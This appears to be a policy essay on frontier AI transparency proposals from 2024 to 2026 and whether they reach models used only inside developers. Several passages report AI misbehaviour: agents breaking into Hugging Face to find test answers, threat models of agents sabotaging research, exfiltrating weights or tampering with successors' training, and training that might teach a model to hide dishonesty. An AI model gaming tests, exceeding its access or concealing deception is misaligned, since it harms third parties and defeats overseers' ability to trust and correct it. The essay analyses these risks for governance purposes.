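# Frontier AI transparency proposals and whether they cover internal AI use, 2024–2026

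## Internal AI use and what transparency rules can require

Frontier AI transparency rules require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems to disclose what they build and how they manage its risks. Policy texts call these companies frontier developers; Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the usual examples. Between 2024 and 2026, developers, research groups and legislators drafted many such rules, and California, New York and Illinois passed transparency laws.

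Many of the rules take effect when a developer releases a model outside the company. But staff often use a new model for coding and research weeks before any customer sees it, and sometimes the company never releases it. This is called internal deployment, or internal use. A growing part of it is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. If each generation speeds up the building of the next, the result is a loop called recursive self-improvement, most of which outsiders could not see.

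Supporters often describe these rules as "targeted" or "minimal" transparency. The rules cover a handful of companies, usually selected by how much computing they used to train a model (counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) and by their revenue or spending, so that startups and university labs are exempt. Those companies must disclose certain information, but they do not need approval to train or sell a model, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's consent before it sells a medicine. A developer that publishes an alarming report and changes nothing has therefore still complied. Any pressure on it comes from the people who read the report, so it matters a great deal who they are and how early they receive it.

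### The usual documents

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which the developer promises some action. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Frameworks change often, and Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, including five in the first seven months of 2026.

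Some developers now keep a voluntary framework and a separate one for legal compliance. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This framework depends on the computing thresholds written into law, unlike the company's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, which remains in place.

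A system card reports how a developer tested a particular model and what the results were, and is usually published with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long. It covers tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, its hacking ability, its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) and its scores on standard benchmarks. It also has a section on how the company made its decision about release.

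Risk reports, which are newer, assess the danger from all of a developer's models together and are published on a regular schedule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's first, appeared in February and began with the threat that Anthropic's own models might sabotage its work. Anthropic's policy is to publish a report every three to six months and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Each report covers every public model. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks well beyond those of models in earlier reports, either from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research. Any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this condition automatically. If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis.

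Those 30 days start when the company makes its own determination, though, not when staff start using the model. Anthropic may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or to comply with the law, provided it discloses that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees see the full text.

Some proposals also include model specifications, which describe how a developer wants its models to behave, and safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

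### One model from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Claude Mythos Preview illustrates these stages well because Anthropic published the dates.

Signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour internal alignment review before letting staff use the model widely, to make sure it would not damage the company's own systems. An early version passed, and internal use began on February 24, 2026. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against general release and offered the model to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

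Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview on April 7, six weeks after internal use began. By then it had given the model to external testers, including government bodies, and used their results. Everyone else had to wait for the card to learn about the February review, the problems Anthropic found in its safety processes once staff were using the model, and the troubling actions early internal versions had taken. This information about internal use reached the public in a type of document that customarily accompanies a release, and Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not making generally available. In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as heavily used inside the company for coding and data generation.

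In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a later model, "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than its best released model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to ship. Anthropic did not have to publish a system card for such a model, and the public learned of it because a risk report was due. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the report appeared on August 14 and covered the period to July 15. Anthropic's policy allows this 30-day lag. The company also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests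 no longer registered improvements in ability.

Outsiders can also learn more if a company lets them in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI set up the pilot voluntarily, so I would not rely on it too heavily as a substitute for a rule.

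### Danger before release

In January 2025, before any of these events, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that internal use needs attention in its own right. METR, a research organization that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, criticized both developers and itself for concentrating testing on the period just before release. That approach suits cars, toys and medicines, where most of the risk falls on the consumer. METR argued that a powerful AI model is different because possessing it or using it in-house can endanger people who aren't customers.

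One danger is that someone could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without the developer's safeguards. Withdrawing a product or ending a model's internal use ends the risks of that use, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as the company keeps them. Another danger is that insiders could misuse a model that the public does not know exists. METR doubted that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use such a system. Finally, a model may pursue goals that nobody intended. METR had in mind AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, which might sabotage research, copy their weights out of the company or recruit human supporters. They could do this during training, before any tests timed to the model's release.

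METR wanted developers to test models before widespread internal use, secure the weights and monitor what models do inside the company. It also wanted disclosure to cover models that are not public. Developers would publish how they decide to build larger models, how they will report dangerous abilities and how they handle the risks of internal use. Stronger whistleblower protection would give the public some assurance that developers follow these published policies. METR conceded that testing before release remains necessary and that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft.

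Publishing a policy does not stop theft, and too much detail could help a thief. Disclosure helps more against misuse by insiders, which is easier when nobody outside knows what the company has. For models that act against their developers' wishes, the benefit depends on whether outsiders can spot a weakness the company missed or press it to fix one it knows about. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to be greatest, for now, in AI systems used extensively inside major AI companies, because these systems could tamper with their successors' training and with the evidence about their own safety.

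OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes unwanted behavior during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

A much more serious case became public the same month. OpenAI agents taking an internal test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the answers. OpenAI (2026) traced the break-in to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it later described as an internal-only research prototype, never intended for release. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first. OpenAI publicly connected its models to it on July 21, explained the prototype's status a week later, and published a full technical report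 in August. One of the report's main findings, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), was that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

OpenAI concluded that the models were fixated on solving the test, which is quite different from the deliberate sabotage that METR described. But a test inside OpenAI, with no release involved, still harmed another company. Even if a rule covers internal deployment, whether it would cover this case depends on how it defines deployment, because the agents were being evaluated and were not doing the company's work.

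*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reports that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and there is debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use. The sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

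Withholding a model from release can be a sensible precaution against misuse by customers, but it does little about the dangers on METR's list. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding a model also exempts it from any rules that apply only once a model is released. If developers stop releasing their best models, the public could know less about the most capable systems than about any others.

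### Four questions for any proposal

Whether a proposal covers internal AI use depends largely on how it defines the developers and models it applies to. A computing threshold can cover a model even if nobody outside the developer uses it. A rule about "deployed" models may leave out internal use entirely, because many texts use "deployment" to mean only release. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, proposed a separate definition of internal deployment in 2025.

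A transparency rule can require disclosure when a developer releases a model, when a model reaches a certain capability, on a set date, or when the developer's models or practices change materially. The choice of trigger affects which models are disclosed. Anthropic's documents, for example, revealed Model 2 because a disclosure was due on a set date, and a rule tied to release would not have covered it.

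Unless the rules require reports to cover internal use and automated research, a developer could report on time and write only about its products. Useful reports would say what internal models have access to, who monitors them, and how much of the company's research they do. Some developers now publish figures on that last point. The Mythos Preview card shows what developers can disclose. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that the model's gains were above the earlier trend, attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research, and said that it held its overall conclusion about automated research with less confidence than for any prior model. An outsider would need to know a good deal about how the company works to dispute that account.

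Developers may disclose information to the public, to a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, or to outside reviewers they select. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. A summary published under the same title by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) lists ways to make companies less reluctant to report. They could disclose different information to different recipients, report damaging information anonymously, and be legally protected from liability arising from what they report. Each of these would probably make reports franker, but the first two would also leave the public with less information. A government that receives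 the full version needs staff who can understand it and respond, so the proposal includes funding for that.

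## The Ball and Kokotajlo proposal of October 2024

In October 2024, three months before METR's essay on the dangers of internal use, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Time, 2024) that developers tell the public about major new capabilities while models are still in development. Ball had opposed California's failed AI safety bill, and Kokotajlo had supported it. Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, and wrote the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that April and ran the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

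The bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose failure to comply caused such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024, after months of heated argument. Ball had been one of its better-known critics.

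Kokotajlo, who supported the bill, had worked at OpenAI for about two years, mostly on forecasting and on planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as the best humans in every area. He resigned because he had lost hope that the company would handle AGI responsibly. He also refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticizing OpenAI, though he risked losing equity worth millions of dollars. After the press reported this, OpenAI changed its policy and he kept the equity.

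### Why both could accept disclosure

Ball and Kokotajlo still disagreed about SB 1047 when they wrote the article, and they explained their differences in late 2024 on the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Ball wanted AI companies to largely govern themselves for the next couple of years, because he doubted that anyone could write good rules for a technology that was still so unsettled. He also feared that regulation would bring the companies and national security officials closer together. He saw OpenAI as a fairly responsible company that had grown too fast to handle its growth gracefully.

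Kokotajlo wanted government and the public to take over more of the decisions from companies. He argued that companies in a race will persuade themselves that whatever they need to do is fine, and he expected them to take far too much risk. One of his examples was deciding whether a new system is safe to use internally for research.

Neither Ball nor Kokotajlo claimed to know how capable AI would become. Their article describes forecasts for the next decade that range from AI having about as much effect as word processing to AI becoming smarter than people. Much of the leading research took place inside OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, which rarely published it, so outsiders had little basis for deciding whether to regulate.

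Ball and Kokotajlo also shared a fear of concentrated power. They wrote that a company could build a world-changing system more or less in secret, and that perhaps only a few senior officials would know of it. They called this "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government". On the podcast, Kokotajlo predicted that the strongest AI agents might never go on sale, because whoever controlled them would no longer need customers' money. Ball said he had started writing about AI partly because he worried about centralized control.

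Ball hoped that the better information from disclosure would improve everyone's incentives and make self-governance work, while Kokotajlo saw disclosure as preparation for heavier regulation, which a better-informed government would design more competently. I think this difference is why they could agree on disclosure but on little else.

The article has four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

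- Developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability.
- Developers publish the specification, or a similar document, that sets out the goals and principles they train a model to follow.
- Developers publish safety cases, with redactions where necessary because these would deal with internal models.
- Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks get legal protection.

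### Announcing a capability during development

The capability measure uses the thresholds in a developer's own safety framework, which the authors call its safety plan. When the developer first observes that a model has reached a threshold, it tells the public that the capability exists but does not have to explain how it achieved it. The announcement could go through the federal AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), which could keep the company anonymous.

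On the podcast, Ball gave the example of Anthropic, whose policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and whose models were then at level 2. If Anthropic saw a model reach level 3 and was convinced of the result, the public would hear about it and could prepare for the abilities associated with that level. The proposal would also require every developer to publish such a plan, as most already had.

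The duty to announce starts with an observation inside the company and doesn't depend on release, so it can apply to a model that is still in training or that the company never intends to sell. For example, the public could have heard about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability when Anthropic's testers found it, rather than when the system card came out in April 2026. This assumes that Anthropic's own plan counted that ability as a threshold. The unreleased Model 2 would have required an announcement only if it had crossed a new threshold in the plan.

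Keeping the method secret was important to Ball. He did not want everything inside OpenAI to become public knowledge, partly because of national security and economic competition and partly because disclosure would weaken the incentive to invent things. Anonymity protects the company further, but it also prevents the public from questioning the company. The company might not stay anonymous for long anyway, since Ball and Kokotajlo list only four leading companies.

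The developer would also not have to disclose in the announcement how many staff use the model, what systems it has access to or how much research it does. The announcement would have to cover automated research only if the developer's plan had a threshold for it, and a model could take over much of the company's research before crossing a threshold as high as Anthropic's.

A more basic weakness is that developers decide which capabilities count, choose the tests and the passing scores, and can revise all of these later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers' frameworks, found that they leave companies a lot of discretion. This may be practical while the science is unsettled, but it limits what outsiders can assess before a risk materializes. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, so many companies may have nobody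 independent to challenge an interpretation of the plan that suits the company.

The proposal also depends on developers testing during development. A company that runs its serious tests just before release would not make its announcement until then, and one that tests an internal model lightly might never make one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of company policies, finds that they commonly address when and how often to test, including during training. Developers still set their own timetables. Ball's phrase about being convinced allows further delay, because a company can spend weeks deciding whether an ambiguous result is real.

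### Objections on the podcast

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He broadly supported the proposal but doubted that companies would follow it in good faith. A company determined to reach AGI first could push out employees likely to complain, or tell fewer people what it was working on. He had heard that staff at the leading companies were already learning about major projects later than before.

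Ball agreed that companies were becoming more compartmentalized and expected security to make them more so. He hoped published documents would at least bring in outside criticism, since researchers in San Francisco would still talk to people elsewhere and read what they wrote. That seems right for plans and specifications, which outsiders can read and criticize, but publishing documents helps much less with an unannounced model that only a small team knows about.

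Labenz then asked why Ball and Kokotajlo had not also proposed letting outsiders inspect models during training. Kokotajlo was entirely in favor. Ball was open to outside checks but did not want the government to run them, because he expected officials to focus on politically embarrassing outputs and neglect the serious dangers. He preferred private institutions, which he compared to the insurance markets that grew up around merchant shipping. Kokotajlo replied that he favored government only for lack of a better option and would gladly consider one. The four measures therefore include no inspection and depend mainly on employees to enforce them.

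### Why the proposal needs whistleblowers

When a company releases a model, customers and independent researchers can test it and compare the results with what the company published. Nobody outside the company can do this with an unreleased model, so if the developer observes a dangerous capability and does not disclose it, only its own staff and perhaps a few contractors will know.

Ball called whistleblower protection essential to a system without government audits. An employee who saw the company depart from its published safety plan could take the evidence to the government, which would then investigate. Ball and Kokotajlo suggested starting from the protections in the final version of SB 1047, which both thought were close to ideal even though they had disagreed sharply about the bill.

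On the podcast, Ball and Kokotajlo described a confidential channel for employees to report concerns to a body such as the Justice Department or the AI Safety Institute. They did not want to protect public disclosure of company secrets, but Ball thought employees often could not substantiate a complaint without revealing some secrets to officials, and he wanted to protect them from being sued for it. Kokotajlo liked the idea of an anonymous hotline. He had concluded from his own departure that legality matters a great deal to employees considering whether to report a concern, partly because they fear lawsuits and partly because they want to obey the law. He thought many would report if the law allowed it, even if they risked losing their jobs.

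Kokotajlo's main example concerned automated research. A company is using a model to do most of its research and discovers that the model is sometimes dishonest. Stopping would mean falling behind competitors. Someone suggests penalizing the model in training for each dishonest answer until no more turn up. This might make the model honest or teach it to hide its dishonesty better. Kokotajlo did not trust a few people with large conflicts of interest to make that decision in private, and wanted employees to be able to ask government experts for a second opinion.

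That goes well beyond catching a company that breaks its own rules, since the company in the example may not have broken any. It would require protecting people who report serious risks as well as those who report violations, and SB 1047's version covered both.

Labenz pointed out that companies could get rid of potential whistleblowers. Ball answered that perhaps 250 people really matter at these companies, and he was betting that many of them have integrity and that the companies can't do without them. Kokotajlo granted that everyone inclined to speak up might be fired or kept out of important decisions, but he still thought the protections were worth having. Both acknowledged that this is a gamble. The protections also don't address tests that nobody ran, unless an employee considers the lack of testing a serious risk in itself.

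A set of recommendations summarized in the newsletter Import AI (2026) also combines public transparency and reports to government with whistleblower protection. It adds third-party audits to check whether the disclosures are true.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Kokotajlo went on to argue, through the AI Futures Project, for much more openness. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a law should apply to large developers as companies and not to particular models or uses of AI. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

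Their case against model-based rules starts with computing thresholds, because training computation had become a less reliable guide to what a model could do. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that improved its answers by spending more computation on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

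Training computation is also hard to measure. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computation used to produce artificial training data. Automated research makes this harder. Suppose a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a powerful successor with computation below the threshold. The law would have to specify whether the successor is covered because a covered model helped invent it, and whether the answer changes if humans did half the work.

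Ball and Ramakrishnan also didn't think a law should apply only once a model shows dangerous properties, since developers would then have a reason not to look for them. They were writing about what brings a company under a law, but the problem also affects the 2024 capability measure, which requires developers to announce what they find. The incentive is probably weaker there, because making an announcement is less of a burden than complying with a whole regulatory regime.

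Ball and Kokotajlo also see problems with rules about uses of AI. Some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, may arise during training, and users can do little to detect or correct them. Such rules can also burden a huge number of ordinary businesses.

They proposed using a company's spending to decide whether it is covered. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI development to banking, where regulators watch firms continuously because a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Medicines are different because changes a manufacturer makes after shipping a drug do not usually make that drug more dangerous.

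This approach can cover internal use, which several of the paper's examples involve. A developer might use a powerful model in-house to trade on financial markets. A misaligned model might help create new models or monitor the company's cybersecurity, passing its faults on to other systems. The danger here comes partly from the access and responsibility the company gives the model, which a rule about the model's own properties could miss.

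The disclosure rule sketched in the paper would also fix some weaknesses of the 2024 measure. Developers would regularly report whether they had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any system they were "training, storing, or deploying", and what tests and precautions they had used. A company that had barely tested its internal models would have to reveal this, whereas under the 2024 measure it could stay silent. Between reports, developers would disclose major decisions likely to greatly increase capability or substantially increase the risk of severe harm, whether or not the decisions involved a release.

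But Ball and Ramakrishnan offered this as an illustration and did not endorse a particular set of requirements. They thought some kind of meaningful transparency was warranted, and named high-stakes internal deployments as a possible subject. A legislature could adopt their $1 billion test and then ask companies only about products. The paper's own example of a rule on model specifications covers only publicly available models.

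One objection is that a developer could split itself into several companies, each spending less than the limit. The authors replied that courts and bank regulators have long experience with such tricks, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. They had a weaker answer to the worry that dangerous capabilities could spread to smaller firms, which was that the largest developers would still need their own rules. I suspect automated research might add to this problem if it lets a small company reach the frontier on a budget below $1 billion.

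### What Ball has argued since leaving government

Ball was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and left the White House soon afterwards. By February 2026 he was writing that American developers had begun to automate large parts of their research. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he noted that new laws in California and New York cover risks from internal use, but complained that they provide no way to check whether developers follow their own published plans. He compared this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors.

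He proposed that independent private bodies, under federal oversight, verify what developers say about safety. He still opposed detailed government safety standards because he thought officials would design them badly. He had also come to think that disclosure without verification was inadequate, which puts him closer to Labenz's 2024 position than he was at the time.

In June 2026 OpenAI hired Ball to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). Before he started, he said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that public release triggers all the regulations governments think about, while many of the important decisions will concern internal deployment. His claim about regulation was too sweeping, given what he had written about the state laws four months earlier. The importance of internal deployment was also one of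 his reasons for taking the job, since he felt he could not get much further on recursive self-improvement without seeing inside a developer.

He published his fullest proposal the same month, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. It would turn the state transparency laws into federal law. It would also regulate the developer as an entity, partly because internal deployments matter and partly because models may eventually change daily or differ for every user. Auditors would test whether a company follows its safety plan and examine how it governs recursive self-improvement. The government could license the auditors, and might require certification or offer certified companies some protection from liability.

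Ball presented these as his own views, not OpenAI's. His other interests include advisory roles with organizations that work on verification and a small stake in an AI insurance startup, all of which he disclosed in February. The argument for checking companies' reports doesn't depend on these interests, but his preference for private auditors over government inspectors deserves some extra scrutiny.

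He acknowledged that his auditors would at first only check companies against plans the companies had written themselves, a weakness the proposal shares with the 2024 capability measure. He replied that developers are currently best placed to write such plans and that there is little time to wait for something better. He expected auditors working inside the companies to learn quickly, and thought that they or a government agency might write common standards after a few years, though OpenAI's public target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028.

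## What developers told the White House in March 2025

In February 2025, four months after Ball and Kokotajlo's article, the White House asked the public for advice on an AI Action Plan. Developers could have endorsed any transparency rule in response, including disclosure during development.

The National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on February 6 on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Anyone could submit up to 15 pages on any AI policy topic by March 15, and the suggested topics included risks, regulation and safety standards. NITRD's *Comments Received*, the official collection, contains 10,068 replies.

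The administration had already made its preferences clear. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government. In its request for comments, the administration blamed that order for "burdensome government requirements" and promised that the new plan would keep such requirements from hampering companies. In Paris that February, Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. A developer that wanted mandatory disclosure would have been asking Trump to restore part of the order he had just revoked.

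### Disclosure and trade secrets

None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked for a law requiring developers to report on their models to the public or the government.

Anthropic came closest to proposing transparency about internal AI use. In its submission of March 6, Anthropic (2025) urged the administration to "encourage" companies to share more about how they develop and test their models and how they protect them from theft. It hoped companies would arrive at "a common standard of information disclosure", so that the federal government would have the information it needed for the next few years. Disclosure would be voluntary, and Anthropic did not propose making the information public. Still, information about how a company develops its models could cover models it hasn't released.

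Google made the most detailed case against mandatory disclosure. It asked the US government, in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025), dated March 13, to oppose rules that "require divulging trade secrets", help competitors copy products or show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards. Google thought overly broad requirements, like those being discussed in the European Union, would do harm with little public benefit. It preferred model cards (short descriptions of a model, similar to system cards) and technical reports, which developers already customarily published. Google wanted these to inform "deployers and end users" (the businesses that build on a model and the people who use the result). A model that never leaves the company has no outside deployers or end users, so nobody would have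 a reason to write such documents for it.

OpenAI (2025), also writing on March 13, proposed that companies work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" to keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities. The Commerce Department would run the arrangement, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Participating companies would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, strong protection for any information they shared, and relief from some state laws. The proposal did not address public disclosure of safety information.

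Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that OpenAI had been calling loudly for AI legislation a year or two earlier. He added that most top AI companies, including OpenAI, had already agreed to voluntary government testing under Biden. OpenAI was therefore asking for a lot in return for cooperation it had already promised.

### Government testing

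All three developers wanted the government to be able to test frontier models, partly because officials know things about weapons that companies don't. Anthropic's plan was the most ambitious. It proposed giving national security agencies the power to assess "any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic", and the classified computing facilities to do it. It also wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute, which was then threatened by mass firings, and to have the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write the tests with the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department.

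Anthropic was also the only one of the three to raise the possibility of mandatory testing. It wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. But it thought the government first needed the capacity to gather and weigh that evidence. Anthropic offered some evidence itself, reporting that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. It also reported that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released earlier that year, answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not specify how much evidence would justify a testing requirement or who would see a developer's results.

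Google wanted NIST and the Commerce Department to develop voluntary evaluations. It also proposed that a company's home government test the company's most sensitive models once and that other countries accept the result. In return, participating developers would gain access to foreign markets, which they need only for models they plan to sell.

OpenAI suggested facilities for testing models on secure federal premises, but did not specify when models would be tested. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer would presumably decide.

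The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also left the timing of tests to developers. Its *FMF Response* (2025) supported "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations by government experts". If "deployment" here means release, the pre-deployment evaluations could happen as late as the tests METR had criticized in January.

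### Federal override of state law

OpenAI and Google both asked for federal law to preempt, or override, state law. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. It argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, and therefore give China an advantage. It proposed exempting participants in its voluntary scheme from state rules on the security of frontier models, and gave the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such rules. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

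Google wanted a single national framework for frontier models, focused on national security, to replace state rules. The framework it proposed included no duty to disclose. Anthropic took no position on preemption in its submission.

TechNet, a technology lobbying group, wanted to stop states from legislating on frontier model development until national standards existed, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, included no binding federal rule to replace the state ones, at a time when states were the most likely source of binding rules. If Congress had agreed to it in 2025, the California and New York transparency laws might never have taken effect.

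Meta and Microsoft concentrated on other issues, at least according to press accounts of their submissions. Platformer reported that Meta devoted most of its filing to defending the free release of model weights. Meta also warned that differing state rules would raise costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Microsoft's filing called for investment in infrastructure and skills, stronger protection against AI fraud, and support for NIST, according to a summary seen by Axios.

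### Internal models and automated research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not mention the use of unreleased models inside a company as a source of risk, or AI systems doing AI research.

A few phrases come close to discussing internal AI use. OpenAI asked the government to reduce barriers to "companies' internal work related to national security domains", a request for more freedom in one narrow area. It also said that the time it takes to improve an AI model "keeps decreasing", citing as evidence that AI now overtakes people on new benchmarks within one or two years, where it once took twenty. It did not suggest that AI was doing any of the work of improving models.

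Anthropic recommended that the federal government study security requirements that might ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". This recommendation is the closest any of the three submissions came to METR's worry about models that act against their developers' wishes. It would not have produced any reports from developers.

In a passage about foreign regulation, Google argued that governments should generally avoid "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". A duty to report isn't necessarily a checkpoint, but any rule that covers internal models has to apply before release, when Google evidently wanted governments not to intervene. Google also argued that whoever has most control over a step in an AI system's life should be responsible for that step. Google did not draw this conclusion, but by that principle a developer would carry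 all the responsibility for internal use, because it builds, deploys and uses the model.

Anthropic told the White House that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, including computer science, could arrive in late 2026 or 2027. Such a system would be very useful for building its successor, so expectations of slow progress do not explain the developers' silence on internal use. The 15-page limit may have played some part, although OpenAI's submission covered copyright, power lines and college savings plans. A likelier explanation is that few people in Washington had started to treat internal use as a separate policy question, and METR's essay had come out only two months earlier.

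### What an outside group asked for

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, shared the administration's goals but still asked for mandatory disclosure. Its *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), submitted on March 14, supported faster AI development, fewer environmental reviews for data centers and a vigorous defense of training on copyrighted material. It also called real-time monitoring of frontier capabilities "a national security imperative".

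The foundation proposed to bring back a modified version of the reporting rule that Trump had revoked. Companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful models with both civilian and military uses would have to disclose information to the federal government. The old rule had selected models by the computing used to train them, but the foundation wanted to select them by capability, for example by requiring disclosure only for models that significantly advance the state of the art. It also proposed a new 24-hour AI Operations Center to assess risks as they appeared. The center would get current information from leading companies through the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

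Because the duty starts with development, this rule could cover a model that the company never releases. The foundation wanted this because OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that their best models were close to weapons-related abilities that would require strong safeguards before release under the companies' own policies. Officials who monitored frontier models would also learn what freely available models might do a few years later.

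However, the proposal would probably not have covered automated research, because the foundation wanted to base the capability measure on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A company would not have to disclose a model that took over much of its research but did no better on those tests. The measure would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, a problem Ball and Ramakrishnan later warned about. The government could reduce this problem by running the tests itself, but it would need access to unreleased models.

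### The Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published its plan in July. Wilson Sonsini counted more than 90 policy actions in it. Developers got much of what they had asked for on evaluation. The law firm Paul Hastings lists an "AI evaluations ecosystem" among the plan's key initiatives. Anthropic welcomed the stronger safety testing and noted that many of the recommendations matched its March submission.

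In the same response, Anthropic called "AI development transparency standards" a crucial next step, so it evidently did not think the plan had supplied them. Without such a standard, developers had no new duty to tell anyone about internal models or automated research. More government testing could include unreleased models, but mainly when their developers chose to offer them.

With Ball as the plan's main staff author, the omission is hard to put down to ignorance of the idea.

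The plan discouraged sending federal AI money to states with AI rules the administration considered excessive. It also called on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to assess whether state AI rules interfere with its authority. Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* described the request to the FCC as a hint of preemptive regulation or lawsuits. Georgetown Law connected this part of the plan with the industry's lobbying and named preemption as one of OpenAI's main requests. The administration had earlier backed a moratorium on enforcing state AI rules, which met substantial resistance.

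### Commercial interest or real concern

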